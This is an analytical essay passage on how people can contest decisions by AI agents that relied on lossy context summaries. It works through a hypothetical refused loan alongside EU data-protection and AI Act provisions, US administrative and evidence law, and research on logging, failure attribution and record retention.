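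A lender usually can't know how a provider trained its model, so it can't tell from the reasoning alone how much the reasoning leaves out. It can still test the reasons the agent gave. If the agent wrote that it excluded the freelance income because it was irregular, the reviewer can change "irregular" to "regular" and run the decision again. If the refusal rate stayed at 0.90, that would be good evidence that the stated reason made little difference, or that the missing amount was enough on its own to cause the refusals.

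The retainer's amount wouldn't appear even in completely honest reasoning, because the model didn't have it. The applicant could read everything the agent wrote on day 9 and find no false statement about how it reached its answer.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Anyone reviewing a case that lasted nine days also has to decide where in the record to look. Researchers test whether a program can do this by giving it the record of a failed run and asking it to identify the decisive step. Shah reports that on Who&When, a collection of 184 such records with human annotations, the best model that simply read the record found the right step only about 14% of the time.

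More recent results are better but uneven. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) converts the record into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then has a model check the graph for ten types of failure. On Who&When, accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 34.5% for hand-built agent systems and from 25.4% to 77.8% for automatically generated ones. On a collection the researchers made by inserting errors into successful runs, it ranged from 28.4% to 54.1%. Without the graph, the best model they tried, GPT-5.1, scored 18.2% on attributing failures. Current models may do better, but a lender shouldn't yet let such a tool decide whether a complaint has merit.

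Some of the difficulty is that researchers define "decisive" differently. Who&When generally marks the first step with a possible mistake. Bi and colleagues object that capable agents often repair early mistakes, so they look for the failure that best explains the bad outcome. They also distinguish an agent that lacked essential information from one that overlooked information in its history. The day-9 refusal belongs in the first category, but a tool that read only the raw record would find the contract in that record and might well classify the refusal in the second.

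Shah's method goes back to a step, has the agent decide again, runs the task forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. This avoids having a model judge the record. An early step can appear to matter only because rerunning from it also gives every later step another chance. To correct for this, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference. Shah tested this on artificial cases with a known cause, and it found the right step.

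On the loan, however, the rule would probably pick the wrong day. It would pick day 9, because deciding again that day with the same summary avoids refusal in 10 runs out of 100, which is a measurable difference. But if redoing the day-5 compaction preserved the 700 in half of the new summaries, refusals would fall to about 51 in 100, the average of 90 and 12. The lender would learn much more from comparing the sizes of the two effects than from knowing only the latest step that made a difference.

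### Whether a lossy summary puts a decision beyond challenge

It can seem to follow from all this that a decision based on a bad summary is beyond challenge. The argument would go:

1. The summary dropped the information.
2. Nobody can recover that information from the summary.
3. So nobody can reconstruct the basis of the decision.
4. So nobody can contest the decision.

The first claim is true in the loan case, but establishing it requires comparing the summary with either the raw record or a document such as the contract. Anyone who has one of these can already answer most of the argument. If the summary is encrypted, the lender may not know whether the claim is true.

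The second claim is also usually true, because many histories can fit the same summary. But it applies only to the summary, and an agent with an archive like the one Zheng and colleagues built can still recover the information from the archive.

The third claim doesn't follow if the lender saved the working context. The model relied on the summary, the income rule and the other input on day 9, and the reviewer can read all of it. She doesn't need to recover the retainer's amount to know the basis for the decision, because the amount wasn't part of it. The argument seems to work because "the basis" first means the text the model had and later means the documents it should have had.

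If the lender kept the full history but lost the summary, the step is partly sound. The reviewer can show what the agent had received by day 5, and can generate new summaries to see how often compaction loses the 700. But without the exact text of the day 9 summary, the reviewer can't be certain that it lost the figure.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third whenever the affected person can show that the outcome was wrong without knowing how the agent reached it. The applicant can do that with her contract and payslip, even if the lender has deleted every log. She doesn't need the 90 and the 12 either, though the lender would need them to fix its compaction.

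The argument holds only for challenges that depend on the lost material. If the credit manager's instruction to ask for proof existed only in the agent's history, and neither the history nor the working context survives, the applicant can't show that the lender didn't follow the instruction.

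## Legal rights to reasons, review and records

The applicant's contract can show that the refusal was wrong, but only if somebody at the lender looks at it. Whether the lender must look at it, give reasons and keep records depends on where she lives. Suppose first that she lives in the European Union, where her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act adds duties to log and explain, but most of these don't apply yet.

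### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the refusal on day 9 is a clear case. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or she has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles her at least to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must include its own safeguards.

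The article doesn't require her to show that anything went wrong. She only has to ask, so what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard is close to zero. But the article doesn't specify when the lender has to change its decision, so the lender could assign an employee who reads only the day-5 summary and upholds the refusal.

Guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests that this would be inadequate. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) advises organizations to check that a human supervisor has the authority to change the outcome, the skill to assess it, independence from pressure and enough time. The supervisor also needs the right information, which can include facts that the automated decision didn't take into account. An employee who saw only the summary wouldn't have that information. The guidance isn't legally binding,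 but a lender that ignored it in Spain would be taking a risk.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. But courts look at what the employee actually does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed these cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

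The work behind a decision can also be split between companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise these rules would not require the agency to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

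The SCHUFA judgment could matter if the lender's agent only writes the summary and a loan officer relies on it to refuse the loan without opening the contract. The applicant could argue that the summary has the same role as the score, since "irregular" is an automated evaluation of her finances and largely determines the outcome. Her argument would be stronger if the summary recommended refusal. It is harder to make when the summary is purely descriptive, because the SCHUFA case was about a number that predicts whether someone will pay. Article 22 would also cover a great deal of ordinary office work if every automatically written note counted as a decision.

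### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on how much an organization must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. When she asked about the assessment, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good.

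An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already been given enough information. She went back to court in Vienna, where an expert drew up a list of what she should receive, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

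Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Even if the system is complex, the person must get an explanation that lets her understand which of her data the decision used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

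The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision without first understanding why it went against them.

The Court then considered the apparent mismatch between the good score the customer received and the bad assessment that lost her the contract. If the agency had simply not sent her the profile it produced for the operator, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. But the agency also had to explain why the two results differed and how it had reached the one the operator used. The Court left the judges in Vienna to establish whether there was a mismatch.

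The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Idaho would therefore have found it much harder to defend the secrecy of its care-budget formula in Europe.

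### What "actually applied" demands of a summary

The Austrian case concerned a score calculated from a fixed set of factors, and the judgment doesn't cover agents or summaries. The loan applicant can still use much of its reasoning.

Suppose the lender's letter reads, "Your documented income is 2,400 a month and we require 3,000." This states the principle the agent applied but not the procedure. It also gives the impression that the lender compared 3,000 with everything she had sent in. An explanation closer to what the Court requires might read:

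"Our system made this decision from a summary of your file that it had written four days earlier. The summary gave your salary as 2,400 a month and described your freelance income as irregular, without an amount. The system counted only your salary. With a documented income of 3,000, you would have met our requirement."

That is only four sentences, and any applicant with a retainer would know how to reply.

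A sensible test of whether the lender must explain the compaction would be whether it changed which of her data could affect the result. It did, because it removed a figure that decided the case under the lender's own rule. The lender could object that compaction is an internal technical step, like copying a file to another server, and that the Court said organizations needn't describe every step. That would be a fair objection if the compaction had preserved everything relevant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it supports a broad reading because it describes the explanation as covering how the data were used as well as which data were used.

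To apply this test, somebody at the lender has to compare the summary with the file before answering her. If the lender left the answer to the agent, which can't recall day 9, it would risk the same kind of mismatch as in the Austrian case. The judgment doesn't require lenders to save the working context, but a lender that hasn't saved it may be unable to describe the procedure it actually applied.

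The applicant can also ask for the summary itself. The right of access covers personal data that an organization has generated, which is why the Austrian customer could obtain her credit profile. A summary of the applicant's finances is personal data too. Requesting it may be her best option, because she doesn't have to show that compaction is part of the "logic involved". The lender normally has a month to reply.

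Once she has the summary, she can use her right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right to completion would help in the hard case where the summary was true but left out the 700 a month. She would have to show that the data were incomplete for the purpose of deciding on a loan, which is easy when the lender has an income rule. Article 16 alone doesn't require the lender to decide again, so she should contest the refusal at the same time.

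The GDPR requires intelligible information, so the lender couldn't satisfy her request by sending her OpenAI's encrypted summary. It would probably have to ask OpenAI to decrypt it. The trade-secret procedure wouldn't help either, because a judge could do little with a text that the lender itself can't read. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that the lender had done all it could. The lender chose the service, though, and the Court has refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so it might not accept this one.

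### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists some of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness and others used in areas such as employment and education. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds its own agent on another company's model is probably both.

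Four provisions matter most to the applicant:

| | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
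| Article 86 | Deployer | Explaining the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that the period must suit the system's purpose and that other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

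Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That would help an applicant who doesn't know an agent handled her case. The GDPR already requires organizations to disclose solely automated decisions, so the new duty matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with an agent's help.

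### Whether Article 86 moved

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The official text of the amending regulation postpones only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, and the regulation neither changes that article nor gives it a new date. Article 86 therefore still applies from August 2, 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms is still the general start date for every provision without a date of its own.

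Even so, an applicant refused today may not be able to use Article 86, which covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of output from a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6, which makes the systems on that list high-risk, is part of Chapter III and was postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that the list already exists, and that the reason for the delay doesn't apply because a lender doesn't need technical standards to explain a decision.

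Her harder problem is Article 111(2), which covers systems already in use. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems put into service before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the provision makes an exception for the Act's prohibited practices but not for Article 86. Read literally, it could exempt for years a lender that started using its agent in 2026.

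The preamble to the amendment suggests a narrower purpose, since it discusses manufacturers that want to keep selling an unchanged product without new certification. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains the provision in the same way. A court might therefore decide that the provision was never meant to remove a person's right to an explanation. How often lenders change their agents may also matter. Replacing the model could well be a significant change in design, while rewording the summarizing instruction probably wouldn't be, even though it can greatly affect what is kept after compaction. Public authorities have less scope to delay, since they must make their high-risk systems comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

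For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a challenge. In any case, Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It would be most useful when a human makes the decision with an agent's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply then.

In that situation, the lender would have to give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. This applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender could formally comply by telling her that an AI system had prepared her file and that her income was too low.

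*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues for much more. BEUC believes that the Austrian judgment should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, partly because both laws use the word "meaningful". It argues that an explanation should cover the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, in enough detail for the person to recognize a breach of their rights. It wants the EU to issue guidelines saying so, and to require deployers to give reasons when they refuse a request because they think they owe no explanation. BEUC campaigns for consumers and predictably reads the law in their favor, but its main argument is sound, because the Act's right to complain to a regulator is of little use to somebody who can't tell what went wrong.

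### Whether the logs would include the summary

*Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that make the system's functioning traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention summaries or working context, and its listed purposes don't include helping a person contest a decision.

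A provider could therefore log the compaction on day 5 as a single line with the time and the number of tokens before and after. This would record the compaction as an event but would be useless to the applicant.

The Act's treatment of other systems gives the provider some support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 12 requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to include input data for credit systems.

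On the other side, logs seem unlikely to make an agent's functioning traceable if they leave out the text it acted on. Summaries can drop a lender's own instructions, and a deployer that is supposed to monitor its agent couldn't detect this from a list of times and token counts. Reading the law to require logging that text is better for agents that decide about people, but the wording doesn't compel this reading, and technical standards or guidelines may settle the matter first.

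Another gap arises when the model's provider does the compaction. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the control of the high-risk system's provider or its deployer. If OpenAI writes the summary on its servers and returns it encrypted, the lender holds a summary it can't read. Supplying the model doesn't by itself make OpenAI the provider of the lender's agent, so neither article clearly requires OpenAI to keep anything.

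The amending regulation gives the Commission's AI Office the power to order companies to preserve data and documents. But this power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it wouldn't normally apply to a lender that rents a model.

### What regulators expect of an agent's memory

Guidance from data protection authorities is more specific than the AI Act. The AEPD distinguishes the memory an agent works from, such as its recent history and saved notes, from the logs that record what it did. It advises that stored information be complete, up to date and free of contradictions, especially if the agent will make decisions about people. This advice explicitly covers the summaries that agents make in short-term memory. Under this standard, the lender should have treated the missing retainer as a defect in the data even if it never affected a decision.

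The AEPD also describes how small errors accumulate in an agent's work. In its example, an agent sends a badly written query to a database, gets incomplete data about a person, treats the data as complete and draws wrong conclusions. The lender's agent made much the same mistake when it treated 2,400 as the applicant's whole income.

The AEPD recommends that organizations be able to trace data through its whole life, including when, where and by whom it was transformed. This involves logging what the agent processed in its reasoning steps, the sources it consulted and the services it used. To make a decision repeatable, the AEPD suggests saving the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, then feeding these back into the agent as a test. A lender that followed this advice would have most of what it needed for the re-runs with and without the contract.

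The AEPD's guidance recommends that the model service keep almost nothing and that the organization record the content separately for each purpose. Logs can become a form of surveillance, and a model that serves many purposes would collect data about people from all of them. A lender could therefore use a provider's zero-data-retention arrangement and still save the day-5 summary in its own records. People must also be able to exercise their rights over both the agent's memory and its logs, so the lender should design both so that it can find a single applicant's data.

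These are recommendations, and the AEPD presents many of them as measures an organization could consider. They will probably matter most after something has gone wrong, when a lender has to show that it took reasonable care.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Organizations now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, except with sensitive data, but they must still tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Guidance published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute describes several types of explanation, including one that covers what data went into a particular decision and how. An applicant in Britain could reasonably cite this guidance when asking whether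 the agent used her contract.

### Reasons supplied after the fact

Suppose the lender finds the lost contract during the dispute and defends the refusal with a new reason, that retainers are too risky to count as income. American courts have dealt with government agencies changing their reasons in this way for more than 80 years, and they generally don't allow it.

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on principles from earlier court cases to stop a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought during a reorganization. The Court found that those cases didn't support the order, refused to uphold it on other grounds the Commission could have used but hadn't, and sent the matter back. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, drawn from its own experience, and the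 Court upheld it in 1947.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis without explaining why, and the government defended the approval with statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that judges must instead review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. If that record didn't show what he had considered, the lower court could require officials to testify.

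In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court declined to consider further policy reasons that the government offered nine months after ending a program that protected some immigrants from deportation. An agency in this position can explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision and justify that, but it can't attach new reasons to the old decision.

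If the applicant were seeking a benefit from a federal agency, these cases would help her considerably. The agency would have to defend its stated reason, that her documented income was 2,400, against a record containing a contract for another 700. An explanation the agent generated for the lawsuit would resemble the statements in *Overton Park*. The agency might argue that the record "before" the decision-maker was only the day-9 context. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because the agency's own software would then determine what evidence the judges saw.

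In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about fees at livestock markets, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence, but that competent subordinates may sift and analyze it first. Acting on a summary is therefore not improper in itself, but it becomes a problem when the summary leaves out the evidence that matters and nobody goes back to it.

When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that judges shouldn't question an official about how he reached his decision. That protection makes less sense for an agent, since a judge can read its saved working context without questioning anyone.

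The comparison only partly applies to private firms. The *Chenery* rule exists because Congress gives agencies the power to decide certain questions, and a court that invented a better reason would be taking over the agency's job. A private lender has no such power and usually doesn't need a good reason to refuse an applicant. If the applicant sued, both sides could generally bring new evidence.

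But for particular purposes, some American laws hold private firms to their original reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, a standard close to the European Court's "actually applied". For 25 months after notifying her, the lender must also keep recorded information it used to evaluate the application. A summary that an agent relied on seems to fit that description better than anything in the AI Act.

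Discrimination law uses similar logic. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing* (1995), a woman sued her former employer, alleging that it had fired her because of her age. During the lawsuit, the employer discovered that she had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court held that the copying couldn't have motivated the firing, because the employer hadn't known about it at the time, but that it could limit what she recovered.

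The European rule governs what the lender has to tell the applicant. Unlike *Chenery*, it doesn't limit the arguments the lender may use to defend the refusal. A lender in the EU could admit that its agent had lost the contract, reconsider her application and refuse her again because it didn't trust freelance income, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result on new grounds in 1947. The lender would have to explain why income that its own rule counts was no longer enough, and if the new decision was also automated, she could contest it too.

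## Who keeps the record, who may see it, and what follows when it is gone

The applicant can use these rights only if somebody kept the record and she can see it, and she controls neither. The lender and its model provider decide what to save, and the tools for reading an agent's history mostly serve the people who build and run agents.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of the 63, 37 clearly described how the system records what the agent does, and two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action. One, a framework by Alfrink and colleagues that covers AI systems in general, described a way to challenge an action and have somebody review it.

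These counts don't measure how many agents lack an appeal procedure. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents that describe the software in detail, one person did most of the document coding, and a company may describe its complaints process somewhere else. Researchers in particular have little reason to mention one in a paper. Another 28 documents got partial credit for contestability because they mentioned something relevant without explaining how it would lead to a review.

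Their more useful point is about people who never gave the agent a task. A user who asks an agent to rebook a family trip can look at its history and complain to the company that sold it. Another traveler on the same booking may have no account, no notice that an agent was involved, and no way to identify the action that lost her a seat. The loan applicant is in the same position. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that outsiders can quote. The lender could print this identifier on the refusal letter, and its staff could use it to find the day-9 context.

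A person contesting a decision also has to know whom to ask. *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (Kerry Thornhill, Contestability, 2026) describes a complaint about a refused personal loan, which Italy's data protection authority decided in October 2026. The applicant had applied through a portal of Poste Italiane, the postal company, but the lender was Deutsche Bank. According to the bank, applicants receive only the outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. The authority fined both companies because their privacy notices hadn't told her that each would receive her data. It did not find that a machine had made the decision.

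Both companies erased her data during the investigation. She had requested erasure in her complaint, so she may have wanted this. But anyone who asks for erasure before challenging a refusal risks destroying their own evidence.

### The IRS pilot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is testing an agent that would prepare files for a person to decide on, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Existing models already flag unusual tax returns. The new tool would do the clerical work that follows, such as organizing correspondence and reading the pages a taxpayer sends in. Jim Clifford, an IRS official, said on November 13 that he wants it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and pass the case to an employee who is ready to decide. He said people would always make the judgments, and he gave no date for deployment.

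In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), Thornhill points out that the report leaves open whether the employee would also receive the original pages, and whether the IRS would keep the summaries. She then gives a hypothetical example, though nobody has reported such a case. A taxpayer whose return is on hold sends a letter explaining that she has moved, and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The tool summarizes these as "address documents provided", and the employee reads the summary and keeps the hold. The taxpayer can't tell whether anyone saw the employer's letter.

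An omission from the summary poses little risk to the taxpayer if the employee gets the pages and has time to read them, but the human decision adds hardly any protection when the employee normally sees only the summary.

Taxpayers also can't rely on a public list to find out which AI tools the IRS uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting. The inventory left out several tools the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. The IRS agreed to all of GAO's recommendations. In September, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks its data quality checks for high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Neither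 review covered the new pilot.

### What to save when an agent decides

An organization could save a snapshot whenever its agent makes a consequential decision, such as refusing an application, cutting a benefit or reporting someone for fraud. For the loan refusal, the snapshot would need to contain:

- the exact text the model received, including the summary, the standing instructions and any notes it had fetched
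- the model's version and settings
- its reply, along with any reasoning the lender can read
- a list of the documents that went into each compaction, with the passages the model actually received
- the identifier on the refusal letter.

Storing the snapshots would cost very little. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, so snapshots for 10,000 decisions would take up about 4 gigabytes. The software, rather than the agent, should write them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents often record their own approvals, which makes those records poor evidence that anyone gave approval.

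The applicant needs the list of documents most, because the working context contains no trace of her contract. The lender must also keep the documents themselves for as long as she can challenge the refusal.

The lender could instead log everything the agent did over the nine days, so that nobody has to decide beforehand which moments matter. If the agent chose on day 7 not to ask the applicant for proof, the log would include that choice, which the lender's software might not have treated as consequential. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that recording every token can produce thousands of events in which a reader can't find the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) instead proposes a single record, made when the decision is issued, that lets someone understand the decision without searching elsewhere.

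There is some evidence that organization matters as much as completeness. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on records of 44 runs by agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find particular pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time:

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links between them | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
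| The same files without that arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The researchers built the format that performed best, and a patient human with unlimited lookups might do better with the unsorted files. Still, a lender could truthfully say it had kept everything while an auditor found less than half of what she asked for.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 88 dealt with auditing how an agent had used its memory. They describe auditing as guesswork when no records were made at the time.

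For the loan, the best arrangement is probably for the lender to keep a snapshot for each refusal, plus a full log that it deletes sooner than the snapshots. If the applicant complains while the log still exists, the lender should stop the deletion for her case.

### Reasons to delete

Besides the applicant's income, the raw record of nine days' work includes her client's name, her bank statements and everything the credit manager typed. Under the GDPR, organizations should collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Preparing for a possible dispute is a legitimate purpose, but it hardly justifies keeping the whole record forever.

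Record-keeping can also turn into surveillance of staff. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Among respondents, 47% said their organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, among other purposes. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that people had changed large amounts of information to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

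This matters to the applicant because some of her evidence comes from staff. The clerk who took her phone call may write less down if he expects managers to use his notes to judge how fast he works. However, most respondents who noticed changes in their organization described them as positive. The survey also relied on self-reports from people recruited online and wasn't specifically about agents. A lender could reduce the problem by forbidding managers to use decision records in performance reviews.

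Deleting records can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force that deleted the images of people its face-recognition system hadn't recognized. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated people fairly.

Logs that nobody can alter worsen the conflict because, as *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes, they collect an organization's most heavily regulated data where it is hardest to delete. Encrypting the data doesn't solve this, because the key usually stays with the organization under audit.

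*aiAuthZ* (2026) offers a compromise. When the retention period ends, its software wipes the encrypted contents of each entry but keeps the hashes and the outcome, so an auditor can still check that nobody has tampered with the log. Years later, the lender could still count its refusals and prove that it had refused the applicant on day 9, but the log would hold too little for the applicant to contest the decision because neither side could read the summary. A related method destroys the encryption keys instead of the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cautions that whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on what the remaining data reveal.

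Under a zero-data-retention contract, the lender can still save its own copy of each text summary, but it has to do so at once because it can't get one from the provider later. If the summary is encrypted, the lender should also get the provider to agree in advance to decrypt it for a dispute.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different retention rules for different kinds of action and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. A lender could keep snapshots of refusals for as long as applicants can challenge them and delete routine records within weeks. This can fit within the GDPR, whose right to erasure doesn't cover data that an organization needs for legal claims. A person who needs data for her own claim can also require the organization to keep it and not use it for other purposes. But she has to make that request before the data is deleted, so the refusal letter should give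 the deletion date.

### Different views for different readers

Keeping a record doesn't mean showing all of it to everyone. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record, each tied to the same identifier so that explanations can't drift away from what happened. In the loan case, the views might be:

| Reader | What the reader needs | What the lender can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The summary of her finances, the rule, and a list of the documents the agent counted | Other people's data and unrelated instructions |
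| The employee reviewing her challenge | All of that, plus her full file | Records of staff performance |
| An outside auditor | The exact working context, the compaction records and a sample of other cases | Names, where the audit doesn't need them |
| An engineer fixing the summarizer | The text before and after compaction | Details that identify the applicant |

This also deals with most trade secrecy claims, because the applicant can see that her retainer is missing without seeing the lender's whole prompt.

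The lender prepares the applicant's view, perhaps with the same summarizer that lost the contract, so the view may omit the contract too. If it lists only the payslip, she should be able to have someone check it against the complete file. She could often find the omission herself by comparing the list with her own copies.

### When nobody can produce the record

Suppose the applicant complains and the lender no longer has the day-9 summary. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats a claim about an agent as undecidable when the evidence it requires is missing. That is right for the question of what the agent relied on, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the refusal. The four main options are to let it stand, presume against the lender, decide the application afresh, or annul the refusal.

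**Letting the decision stand** is the simplest option, and it follows from the ordinary rule that whoever challenges a decision has to prove her case. It is fair enough when the lender told her how long it would keep the record and she complained years after that period ended, or when she had the data erased herself. It would be a bad general rule, because a lender would benefit from deleting its summaries quickly, including the worst ones.

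**Presuming against the lender** removes that benefit. American federal courts have detailed rules on when they may do this, and the rules are stricter than one might expect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the court set out three conditions that come before any sanction for losing electronic evidence:

1. The party should have preserved the evidence because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one.
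2. It lost the evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the evidence.

If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", according to the rule as quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*. The court may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

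Suppose the lender's software deletes summaries after 30 days. If the applicant first complains on day 45, the lender probably had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the software deleted the summary, and the rule doesn't help her. If she complains on day 20 and nobody stops the automatic deletion, the court could let the jury hear about the loss but couldn't presume that the summary omitted her retainer. The court could presume this if a manager had the summary deleted to defeat her claim.

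The lender might also argue that it can replace the lost summary by running the compaction again on the saved history, but this would work only if all the new summaries treated the retainer the same way.

Several American appeal courts used to allow a presumption that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if that party was only negligent. *Rule 37(e)* explains that the current rule ended this for electronic evidence but left the law on physical evidence unchanged. In some courts, a lender could therefore face a harsher penalty for carelessly losing a paper contract than for carelessly losing the electronic summary that replaced it. The stricter test for electronic evidence protects companies from ruinous penalties over one missing email among millions, but it makes less sense when the missing evidence is a single text that a company's software used to decide somebody's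 case and that the company could have saved at almost no cost.

When records are lost, the outcome also depends on how much a court or regulator presumes. Suppose a lender has lost all its summaries, 100 refused applicants complain, and 30 of them can document the required income of 3,000. Presuming that every refusal was wrong would give loans to 70 people who haven't shown that they qualify. Only the 30 would benefit if the presumption were just that each summary left out what the applicant says it left out. This narrower presumption seems clearly better for loans, because it makes up for the missing record without changing the lender's rule.

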